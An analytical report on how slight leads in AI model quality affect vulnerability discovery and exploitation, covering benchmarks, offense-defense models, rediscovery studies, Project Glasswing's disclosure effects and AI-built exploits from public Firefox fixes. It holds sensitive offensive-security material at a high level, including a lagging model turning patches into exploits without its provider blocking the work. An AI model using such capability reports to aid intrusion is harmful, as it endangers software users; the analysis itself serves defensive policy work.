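Mythos 5.2 is about eight points ahead of Mythos 5.1, the largest lead that counts as slight. Its odds of completing a CyScenarioBench task were double those of Mythos 5.1, and its odds of success on CVE Rediscovery were about 2.4 times as high. These figures correspond to a slope *a* of around 0.1 per point in the logistic formula, half the smaller of the two slopes in the invented example at the start. On these two tests, a slight lead brought a modest gain, and success at attacking rose no more steeply than success at finding vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic was comparing its own models and gives no margins of error here.

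Results rose much more steeply on ExploitBench, where in May a lead of about four months over GPT-5.5 multiplied the odds of escaping V8's sandbox by about 20. Two differences probably explain this. GPT-5.5 could barely escape the sandbox at all, whereas all three models in the table complete most CyScenarioBench tasks. V8 is also unusually well protected, so one missing skill was enough to stop a weaker model.

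Models that are close in other ways still differ in how well they build exploits for such targets. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its security tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The gap between successive OpenAI models was smaller. GPT-6 Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 30.3%, so Astra's odds of success were 1.7 times Sol's. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't show whether a later model is better. Some of the progress may come from memorization. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when it exploited old Linux flaws. OpenAI therefore built another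 version of ExploitBench from flaws that were at most three months old.

Exploit building improves steeply with model quality, but only against targets that the weaker model can barely exploit. Once both models can do the work, a slight lead changes the success rate by a few tenths at most. Whole attacks on undefended networks follow the same pattern, with a sharp difference when only one model gets past the hard steps. Finding known flaws improves fairly little with model quality, but none of these tests measures how many more unknown flaws a slightly better model would find.

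## Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

The argument that small leads compound through the flaws a defender misses depends on the better model finding every flaw the weaker one finds, and more. The tests in the previous section mostly count how many flaws each model finds, so they can't show whether this happens.

### The attacker's remainder

Suppose a country's software contains 1,000 serious flaws. An attacker finds a share *a* of them. The defender finds a share *d* and immediately fixes all the flaws it finds, which real defenders rarely manage.

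In the case of independent discovery, one side's finding a flaw says nothing about whether the other side finds it. The defender then misses a share 1 − d of the attacker's finds, and the attacker's remainder is

R = 1,000 × a × (1 − d)

In the case of nested discovery, the remainder is

R = 1,000 × (a − d)

or zero if the attacker finds no more than the defender.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Remainder if independent | Remainder if nested |
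|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 47.5 | 0 |
| 97% | 95% | 48.5 | 20 |
| 95% | 97% | 28.5 | 0 |

The last two rows show that, in both columns, the attacker has 20 more usable flaws when it holds the two-point lead than when the defender does. If discovery is independent, the attacker goes from 28.5 flaws to 48.5, and it could probably do much the same damage with either number. If discovery is nested, it goes from none to 20, so it can attack through unknown flaws only if it has the lead.

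With independent discovery, suppose one side finds 97% of flaws and the other finds 95%. The remainder, meaning the flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses, is 1.7 times as large when the attacker has the higher share as when the defender does. That factor is the ratio of the two sides' odds of finding a flaw. Eight index points roughly doubled the odds of success on Anthropic's two tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. If the same held for unknown flaws, a lead of that size would roughly double the attacker's remainder, which is a useful advantage but far from the all-or-nothing result of nested discovery.

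Real searches fall between these cases, if only because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose 500 of the flaws are easy and each side finds 90% of them, while the other 500 are hard and each side finds 10%. Each side still finds half of all the flaws, but the attacker finds only 90 that the defender missed, instead of 250, because both sides find mostly the easy ones.

A lead also matters less if the two sides find even a small share of flaws independently. Suppose that discovery is nested for 900 flaws, meaning the stronger side finds everything the weaker side does, and independent for another 100. An attacker that finds 97% of each group against a defender's 95% has about 23 flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker finds 95% and the defender 97%, the attacker still has about three, which may be enough.

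### When both sides search harder

The rise from 9.9 to 250 and the fall to 47.5 illustrate a result from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They asked what happens to the balance between attack and defence when both sides invest more. For zero-days, their formula for the number an attacker can expect to acquire is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where *N* is the number of flaws, and *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's effort, in units that each yield one expected discovery. Dividing both efforts by *N* turns this into the formula for independent discovery above. If both sides make the same effort *x*, the result is x(N − x)/N, which rises until each side has found half the flaws and then falls to zero.

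When both sides put in little effort, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. At this stage, more effort by both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. But the number of flaws is finite, and as the defender gets close to finding them all, fewer are left for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to defending a border, where a small army leaves gaps for an attacker to break through but a large enough one can cover the whole line.

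The formula depends on three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear during the search, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing these assumptions, for example by allowing correlation or diminishing returns, does not remove the rise and fall. They also find that more correlation favours the defender, as the comparison of nested and independent discovery suggests.

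They were partly answering Eric Rescorla, who questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) whether defenders gain much by looking for flaws. Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the particular flaws defenders find and fix, so fixing them barely reduces the attackers' supply. Under the formula, his argument holds when defenders find few flaws, since finding 1% of them reduces the number left to the attacker by only 1%, but it fails when defenders find most of them.

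However, a fall in the number of usable flaws may not make a country safe. If the defender has found D of N flaws, an attacker can expect one usable flaw once it has found N/(N − D). Against a defender that has found 950 of 1,000, the attacker needs to find only 20, or 2% of the total. If both sides are equally good, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws drops below one only when each side has found more than 99.9% of the 1,000. So if discovery is independent and one flaw is enough to get in, the defender has to find nearly every flaw, and a slight lead isn't enough to do that.

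Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as equivalent to more effort by both sides. They therefore expect automation to help attackers at first and defenders later, although the short-run effect is ambiguous because attackers and defenders may find the same flaws more often when they use automated tools than when people search by hand. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) also expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, but the balance may later tip toward defenders if they coordinate.

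### From sparse to dense search

Search is sparse when each side examines only a small part of the software, and dense when both examine nearly all of it. For most of computing history it was sparse, because few experts could find flaws by reading code, and the work was slow. Fuzzing, or feeding a program junk data until it crashes, automated part of this work, but someone has to set it up for each program, and it misses many kinds of flaw. An AI model can read almost any code with little preparation, so dense search is becoming practical.

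Dense search makes a slight lead more important. Suppose that, out of 1,000 flaws, two models can each find the same 900, with a 10% chance per flaw in each run. The better model can also find 50 harder ones at the same rate, and neither can find the last 50. The table shows the attacker's remainder when both sides make the same number of independent runs. All these figures are invented.

| Runs by each side | Attacker has the better model | Defender has the better model |
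|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 81 |
| 7 | 251 | 225 |
| 50 | 54 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | almost none |

After one run, what each side finds is mostly due to chance, and having the better model hardly matters. After 100 runs, both sides have found nearly everything their models can find, so the main difference between them is the 50 harder flaws that only the better model can find. The attacker has those 50 flaws to use if it has the better model, and none if the defender does. When both sides search thoroughly, their findings therefore go from nearly independent to nearly nested, meaning that the side with the better model finds almost everything the other side does.

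It is uncertain how far this has gone in practice. Suppose that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code that defenders searched. An attacker that found the same share independently of the defenders would have between 160 and 210 usable flaws for every 1,000 that existed at the start. If the defenders had also found every flaw the attacker found, the attacker would have none.

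A share that high is plausible because much of this code had probably never been searched thoroughly for security flaws, so the model could find the easy ones first. Many severe flaws are also simple to recognise once somebody reads the right lines. But some kinds are much harder to spot by reading, such as errors that occur only when two operations happen in a particular order, some cases where a program uses memory it has already released, and weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. Nobody knows how many of these remain, and a better model could find enough of them to show that the estimate was far too high.

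### How often people found the same flaw

Most data on rediscovery, where someone finds a flaw that another person has already found, predate AI models that could search for flaws well. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws in four software projects. Nearly all were of high or critical severity, although they also included medium-severity ones for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

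| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to the Belfer Center's summary. Herr and his co-authors then found that many of the Chrome duplicates were repeated reports from Google's own testing system or from the same person.

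The corrected rates are probably still too low. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. Some projects also fail to record duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret don't appear in the data.

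*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon, measured how often outsiders found and disclosed flaws that an attacker was keeping secret. It used records of 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group that the researchers code-named BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a government. In a typical 90-day period, outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 5.7% over a year and 40% over the whole 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

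Such long lives suggest that a government could keep most of its zero-days for years, even while many other people searched the same software. But RAND compared one private collection only with public disclosures. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that critics of government stockpiles worry instead about whether rival governments and criminals secretly hold the same flaws. Ablon acknowledges the limitation and says that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

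A leak of exploits belonging to the US National Security Agency provides a little evidence about such collections. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already used one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had fixed it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warn that nobody knows how representative the five were.

Overlap may also depend on how mature the software is. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model by Katie Moussouris in which attackers and defenders shared 9% of the flaws they found in young software and 0.8% in mature software. These figures come from a simulation, and as of 2017 its methods had not appeared in a formal paper.

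Low rediscovery rates can occur whether discovery is independent or nested, meaning that the stronger group finds everything the weaker one does. If discovery is independent, defenders find the same share of an attacker's flaws as they do of all flaws. RAND's estimate that the public rediscovers 5.7% of a private group's flaws each year therefore fits independence if the public finds 5.7% of all flaws each year. But nested discovery could produce the same figure if the private group found far more flaws than the public did. Telling the two apart would require the total number of flaws, which nobody knows.

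There is some sign that flaws that are harder to find are less often found twice. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity categories. If severe flaws are harder to find, the flaws attackers most want are also more likely to be known to only one side.

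### How much AI models overlap

The tests described earlier reveal only a little about whether different models find the same flaws. Hacktron's test on Fider partly supports nested discovery. GPT-5.5 found all seven serious flaws, so no other model found a serious one that it missed. But of the eight less serious flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found five and GPT-5.5 found four, so Sonnet must have found at least one that GPT-5.5 did not.

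In Semgrep's tests on whole files, Qwen 3.6 Plus did better on the OpenBSD flaw and Claude Opus 4.6 on the FreeBSD one, which suggests more independence between models. AISLE's cheap scanner also found a memory error about 26 years old in FreeBSD, where Anthropic had already searched with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may still be able to find the error, since Anthropic may not have searched that part of the code, or may have found the error without publishing it.

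Cloudflare found that other leading models, run in the same scaffold as Mythos Preview, caught many of the same bugs, which suggests a large overlap. A shared scaffold probably increases the overlap because it directs every model to the same parts of the code with the same instructions. Two governments that build their own scaffolds might find fewer flaws in common.

Even two copies of the same model will find different flaws if each searches only once. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, and both sides run it once, the defender will miss that flaw in 90% of the cases where the attacker finds it. If the defender runs the model 50 times, that falls to less than 1%.

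A defender can therefore find more of the flaws an attacker would find by running the attacker's model as well as its own. Fuzzing offers a precedent. Herr and colleagues point out that many rediscoveries involve two parties using similar or even the same tools. A defender with a strong closed model could still benefit from running GLM-5.3 many times over its code, because attackers can download GLM-5.3 too. The defender can't do this with a model that a rival government keeps secret.

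### Do flaws run out?

If most flaws can be found by several models, a good search should leave little for the next model to find. This seems to have happened with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Earlier AI tools had prompted hundreds of fixes, and Mythos Preview then found only one low-severity flaw.

In Firefox, by contrast, each new model found flaws that earlier searches had not found, as expected under the compounding argument. Anthropic had already searched part of the browser with Opus 4.6 when Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found many more flaws with Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81.

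Size may explain much of the difference. Firefox has far more code than curl, so even a large search can leave parts of it unread. Firefox also runs programs from any website a user visits, which gives attackers many more ways to trigger an error. The same model could therefore be searching curl much more thoroughly than Firefox.

The counts also don't show how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from more searching. Mythos Preview might have found some of the 81 flaws with a few more runs. Others may have been in code that developers added after the earlier search. A fairer test would give both models the same budget to search a version of Firefox in which the flaws found by the older model had been fixed. If the older model found nothing more and the newer one found 50 flaws, that would be strong evidence that the newer model can find flaws the older one can't.

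### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the 1,000 flaws as a fixed set, but developers keep adding new code, which can contain new flaws. Suppose a defender has found 950 of the original flaws and searches again every six months, while developers add 20 new flaws a month. By the next search there will be 120 new flaws, more than twice the 50 old ones that remain. An attacker who searches each release immediately could find most of the new flaws first, even with the weaker model.

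Software makers can reverse this order by searching new code before they release it. If they found 95% of the 120 new flaws in time, only six would reach users. Makers have this advantage because they see the code first, whether or not they have the better model. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run if tools let defenders find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

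Attackers can also choose where to look. Public reports show which parts of many open-source programs fuzzing covers, so an attacker can concentrate on the rest. If each side finds half of the 1,000 flaws, an attacker that perfectly avoided the defender's half would have 500 usable flaws instead of 250. If each side finds 95%, avoiding the defender's finds would raise the attacker's usable flaws only from 47.5 to 50, because the defender missed only 50.

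Defenders don't search all software equally well. A country might find 95% of the flaws in its browsers and almost none in the software that runs its water pumps, including old programs that nobody maintains any more. An attacker that wants to damage the water supply can ignore the browsers. A slightly better AI model matters little for attacking the pump software, since even a weaker model is searching code that no defender has examined.

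Governments may also want flaws that other searchers ignore. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency can combine several minor or awkward flaws into a working exploit, while less skilled groups have to wait for a flaw they can use immediately. Most rediscovery figures cover only serious flaws, so they are little help in estimating how often others find the minor or awkward ones in an agency's stockpile.

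Finally, a better model may be able to find kinds of flaw that the weaker one doesn't recognise. If there are 200 such flaws besides the known 1,000, a defender that thought it had found 95% of the flaws has found only 79%. The side with the better model could use these flaws until the other side caught up.

A defender whose model is worse at building exploits might find a flaw, judge it harmless and leave it in place, even though a rival's better model could exploit it. Ablon advised attackers in 2017 to revisit flaws they had thought unexploitable. Whenever a stronger model appears, defenders have the same reason to recheck the flaws they left unfixed.

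## What happened when defenders had the better model first?

For about five months in 2026, a small group of companies could search their software with a better model than outsiders had. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a working paper from Queen Mary University of London, used this period to measure the effect of a defender's lead. The paper compared companies that had Claude Mythos Preview with companies that did not, before and after the first group got it.

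### Who had the model, and when

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with twelve launch partners, including itself. The others included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. Many had already used the model for several weeks. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, which it did not name.

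Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any point, because Anthropic bars them from all its models. Mosk therefore used 267 Chinese firms as his main comparison group, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers such as Tenda. He also used a second group of 26 large firms from elsewhere, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but ended that comparison in May because some of them may have received the model in June. Adding nine Russian firms to the Chinese group did not change the result, but those firms had disclosed only ten flaws in the period.

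Mosk's data cover 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all have an entry in the CVE List, the international register that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. Another 720 appear only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affects, regardless of who found it. To see which flaws attackers used, he relied on two catalogues, one from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the security company VulnCheck.

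The main estimate compares changes, since the two groups were never alike. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month on average, while most Chinese firms disclosed fewer than one. In simplified form, the equation is

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access

where *N* is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and *access* is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures how much more disclosures grew at firms with access than at firms without it. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

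### Many more disclosures, including serious ones

Between October 2025 and September 2026, firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have if their disclosures had followed the same trend as the Chinese firms' (β = 0.784, and e^0.784 ≈ 2.2), or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month. The estimate is imprecise because the group has only 13 firms, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 240%. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier.

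The model might have found only the errors that are easiest for AI, so Mosk repeated the calculation for different kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Increase relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All flaws | about 120% |
| High-impact flaws | about 150% |
| Flaws an outsider can exploit remotely without a password | about 110% |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | about 105% |
| Memory errors, which AI finds most easily | about 90% |

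The extra flaws were therefore not mostly trivial. They also don't look like old reports that the firms had been holding back. Releasing a backlog would have raised the median time between when a firm reserved an identifier for a flaw and when it published the flaw, but that time fell from 75 days to 22.

The Glasswing firms did not take longer to fix flaws either, at least for the flaws that Mosk could see. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' reports to software makers and notes when the fix appears. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Organisations that package and distribute Linux also passed on the firms' fixes as fast as before, usually within a day.

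But these records contain only flaws that somebody had already fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months, so his data may be missing a backlog of undisclosed flaws.

### Researchers without the model searched elsewhere

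Software makers also pay outside researchers a bounty for each valid report of a flaw. These researchers did not have Mythos Preview, and after April they were competing with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it. In the code of other firms outside China, the first researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws as the second.

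Researchers kept working, so part of the benefit may have reached firms outside the programme. But the decline was small, about one flaw every two years for researchers who had mostly searched the Glasswing firms' code. It may have begun before the launch, because their reports on that code were already falling slowly during 2025.

### What else could explain the rise

The Glasswing firms published more flaws, but Mosk can't observe how many remain. A firm that discloses 70 flaws a month instead of 30 is safer if its total number of flaws is falling. If it started with 50,000, or adds new ones as fast as it removes old ones, the gain may be small. Firms also choose whether to publish flaws, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they can tell foreigners. Mosk found no sign that Chinese firms began to disclose less after April, but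 public records wouldn't show flaws the government kept secret.

Anthropic picked some of the largest software makers in the world as partners, which had the staff and money to use a new tool. It also gave them free use of the model. Like Epoch AI's count of disclosures, the comparison does not separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger search.

Reports from outsiders are another reason for caution. The firms' own teams went from about 4 credited finds per firm per month to 32, which is hard to explain without the new model. But these finds account for only about a third of the overall rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Outside reports roughly tripled, mostly because of researchers with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other partners, but many were probably newcomers using models that anyone could buy.

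The monthly averages for individual firms also differ a great deal.

| Firm | Access to Mythos Preview | Jan 2024 – Mar 2026 | Apr – May 2026 | Jun – Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | From launch | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | From launch | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Cisco | From launch | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Linux Foundation | From launch | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a launch partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
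| Intel | Not a launch partner | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |

The Linux Foundation had the model from the start, and its disclosures hardly changed. Oracle's disclosures grew about 26-fold after the programme expanded. Oracle may have been among the organisations that joined in June or have used another company's model.

### How large was this lead?

We can use Glasswing's effect to judge slight leads only if we know how far ahead the partners were, which depends on whom we compare them with. When the American government ran ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

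GLM-5.2, released only in June, was among the best models Chinese firms could use. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it about as capable on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Epoch AI's index implies that Mythos Preview was roughly nine months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6. The Glasswing firms' lead over Chinese firms was therefore longer than the seven months that count as slight, at least until August, when Z.ai began supplying GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws in Z.ai's own tests.

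If a smaller lead brings a smaller gain, the 120% figure is a rough upper limit on how much a slight lead would increase a defender's disclosures. It is a less reliable limit for discoveries, because many were still unpublished.

The comparison with large firms outside China is closer to the case of a slight lead. From late April, those firms could use GPT-5.5, which was about four months of progress behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of the other firms, a result at the edge of statistical significance on the standard test.

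Part of the difference between 40% and 120% is due to timing. The comparison with large firms covers only the first two months of access, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch, so some of the 26 firms may have had it without Mosk knowing, which would make the measured gap too small.

### Did attackers lose anything?

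Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days. Their share of disclosed flaws fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large firms elsewhere.

These percentages can fall without customers facing fewer attacks. If a firm discloses 1,000 flaws one year and 2,000 the next, and attackers exploit 14 each year, the share exploited halves from 1.4% to 0.7%.

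This is close to what happened. Of the flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive. Most of the extra flaws were ones no attacker was known to be using. Searching source code turns up many such flaws, whereas defenders often discover a zero-day only because they caught someone exploiting it.

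He did find that the extra disclosures brought no visible surge in attacks, even though each one tells attackers about a flaw. The additional flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers seem to have had more flaws to choose from than they could use.

However, the numbers are too small to show whether defenders got ahead. They rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and before April attackers had probably already prepared most of the ones they used in the summer. If defenders did fix flaws that attackers would have exploited in the future, the number of zero-days should fall later.

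Public evidence that a flaw has been exploited also takes longer to appear for Chinese products, typically 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for Glasswing firms. In the months Mosk compared, the records show that attackers exploited eight flaws in Chinese products within three months and 59 at the Glasswing firms, so a few late reports could change the comparison.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

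On 9 November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Garrity counted fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. Anthropic (2026) reports a higher number for the same date on the ledger's accompanying dashboard, 629 findings patched. The ledger also lagged in June, when Garrity noticed that it showed 27 fixes although Anthropic was already citing 88 published security advisories (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

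The fix rate also depends on what counts as a finding. Most of the 37,966 findings are suspected flaws that no outside expert has checked, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported.

| Fixes counted | Out of | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| 217 in the ledger | 37,966 suspected flaws | 0.6% |
| 217 in the ledger | 7,349 findings listed in the ledger | 3% |
| 629 on the dashboard | 5,087 findings reported to maintainers | 12% |
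| 629 on the dashboard | 3,635 findings that maintainers acknowledged | 17% |

Even the highest of these rates is low after seven months. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The rate was about the same in November, although the later count includes minor flaws. This weakens the best defence of Anthropic's programme, which is that fixing takes time and many reports are recent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

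Much of the delay occurs before a maintainer sees anything. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% of those. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic blamed the delay on a shortage of people to check the rest. The company began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, and it launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves.

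This gets findings out sooner but gives volunteers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still open. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) adds that Stenberg credited Anthropic with a significant flaw that curl fixed in October. Later searches therefore found something worse than the one minor flaw Mythos Preview had found in the spring, when curl seemed to have almost no flaws left to find.

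Outsiders can't check most of the programme. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures whose details it would not release. Some secrecy is normal while a maker prepares a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out a more lasting gap in the evidence. The ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits what Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs in its own products.

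Garrity's and Mosk's results differ largely because they studied different situations. Mosk mainly studied large companies that searched their own code and paid their own engineers to repair it, while Garrity studied reports that Anthropic sent to other people's projects, many of them run by volunteers. Mozilla, which has its own engineers, fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after searching it with Mythos Preview. Defenders with a better model seem to get flaws repaired faster when they control the code than when they report flaws to someone else.

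Garrity and Mosk also disagree about what a low rate of exploitation means. Garrity counted 442 entries in the CVE List that credit Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of those flaws. He takes this as a sign that the findings matter little. Mosk would expect a low rate if defenders found dangerous flaws before attackers did. The rate alone can't show who is right, because attackers exploit neither harmless flaws nor dangerous ones that are repaired in time.

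### How a fix helps followers

Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to rivals, which gives them part of the leader's advantage until users install the fix. A rival whose model would have missed the flaw now only needs a model good enough to exploit it.

More discoveries make this problem larger. If a software maker publishes *f* fixes a month, and users take *g* months on average to install each one, then the number of flaws that are public but still open on a typical computer is

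E = f × g

Before Mythos Preview, Microsoft disclosed about 100 flaws a month. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 at once and credited AI for the volume, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If users take half a month to install updates, *E* rises from 50 flaws to 700. To bring *E* back to 50, users would have to install every fix in about a day.

A user who installs Microsoft's updates for these 700 flaws is safer than before. But a user who waits is now exposed to anyone who can work out a flaw from its fix, not only to those who could have found it themselves. Few such flaws lead to attacks. Microsoft disclosed more than 4,000 in the first ten months of the year, while CISA added 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones. However, attackers need only a few useful flaws, and a longer list gives them more to choose from.

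### A lagging model and six versions of Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, which tested how well a follower can do this. The experiment covered the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information public on the day of release.

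The model succeeded against all six, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company that supplied the model blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The six-out-of-six result counts versions rather than attempts, and six is a small sample. If the model's real chance against a version were only 61%, it would still succeed against six in a row about 5% of the time. The six cases also weren't independent. Every attack on the most recent versions needed a second, non-public flaw in addition to the one that a fix had revealed. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, so later versions should be harder to attack in this way.

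The cost of about $1,000 per version leaves out most of what the researchers spent. They used more than $100,000 of computing on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal group would have to pay some of that once, and could then attack each new version cheaply. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome and never succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked.

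Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview also built working exploits from fixes, eight from 18 Firefox fixes and eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Windows source code is not public, so keeping code secret doesn't prevent the problem. These results aren't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted exploits per fix and Epoch AI counted successes per version. Together, the two sets of results suggest that both the leading model and one some months behind can exploit the patch gap in Firefox.

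Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until release, and release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. For a browser that updates itself, the follower's opportunity may last a few days. By contrast, an attacker that finds flaws with a better model doesn't publish them, so they stay private until someone catches the attacker using them or discovers the same flaws.

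### The disclosures of October 2026

In the second half of October, several critical flaws in widely used software became public within days of one another, and security specialists began to speak of "Black October". The most serious were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. The pair, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of a server.

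Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows up on what attackers did with the main ones.

| Problem | Fix or block | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| A flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | 21 October | CISA lists it as exploited; few details are public |
| Four flaws in Plex, a media server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
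| A maximum-severity flaw in GitLab, a platform for developers | 21 October | No public reports |
| An earlier flaw in GitLab | 12 October | GitLab detected attempts |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, a company that certifies websites | 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

Sundararajan's *Black October*, an article in The Indian Express, reports that two groups used AI to find the PHP flaws. The security company Calif used OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, and Google's security firm Wiz used its own models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work. The discovery was therefore a success for defenders with strong models, at least until the details leaked before a fix was ready.

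Volunteers then had to finish the fix while attackers already knew about the flaw. The head of Cloudflare said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it. The first fixes did not cover older versions of PHP. Governments, schools and hospitals in several European countries took websites offline as a precaution, according to a Reuters report cited in Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software*.

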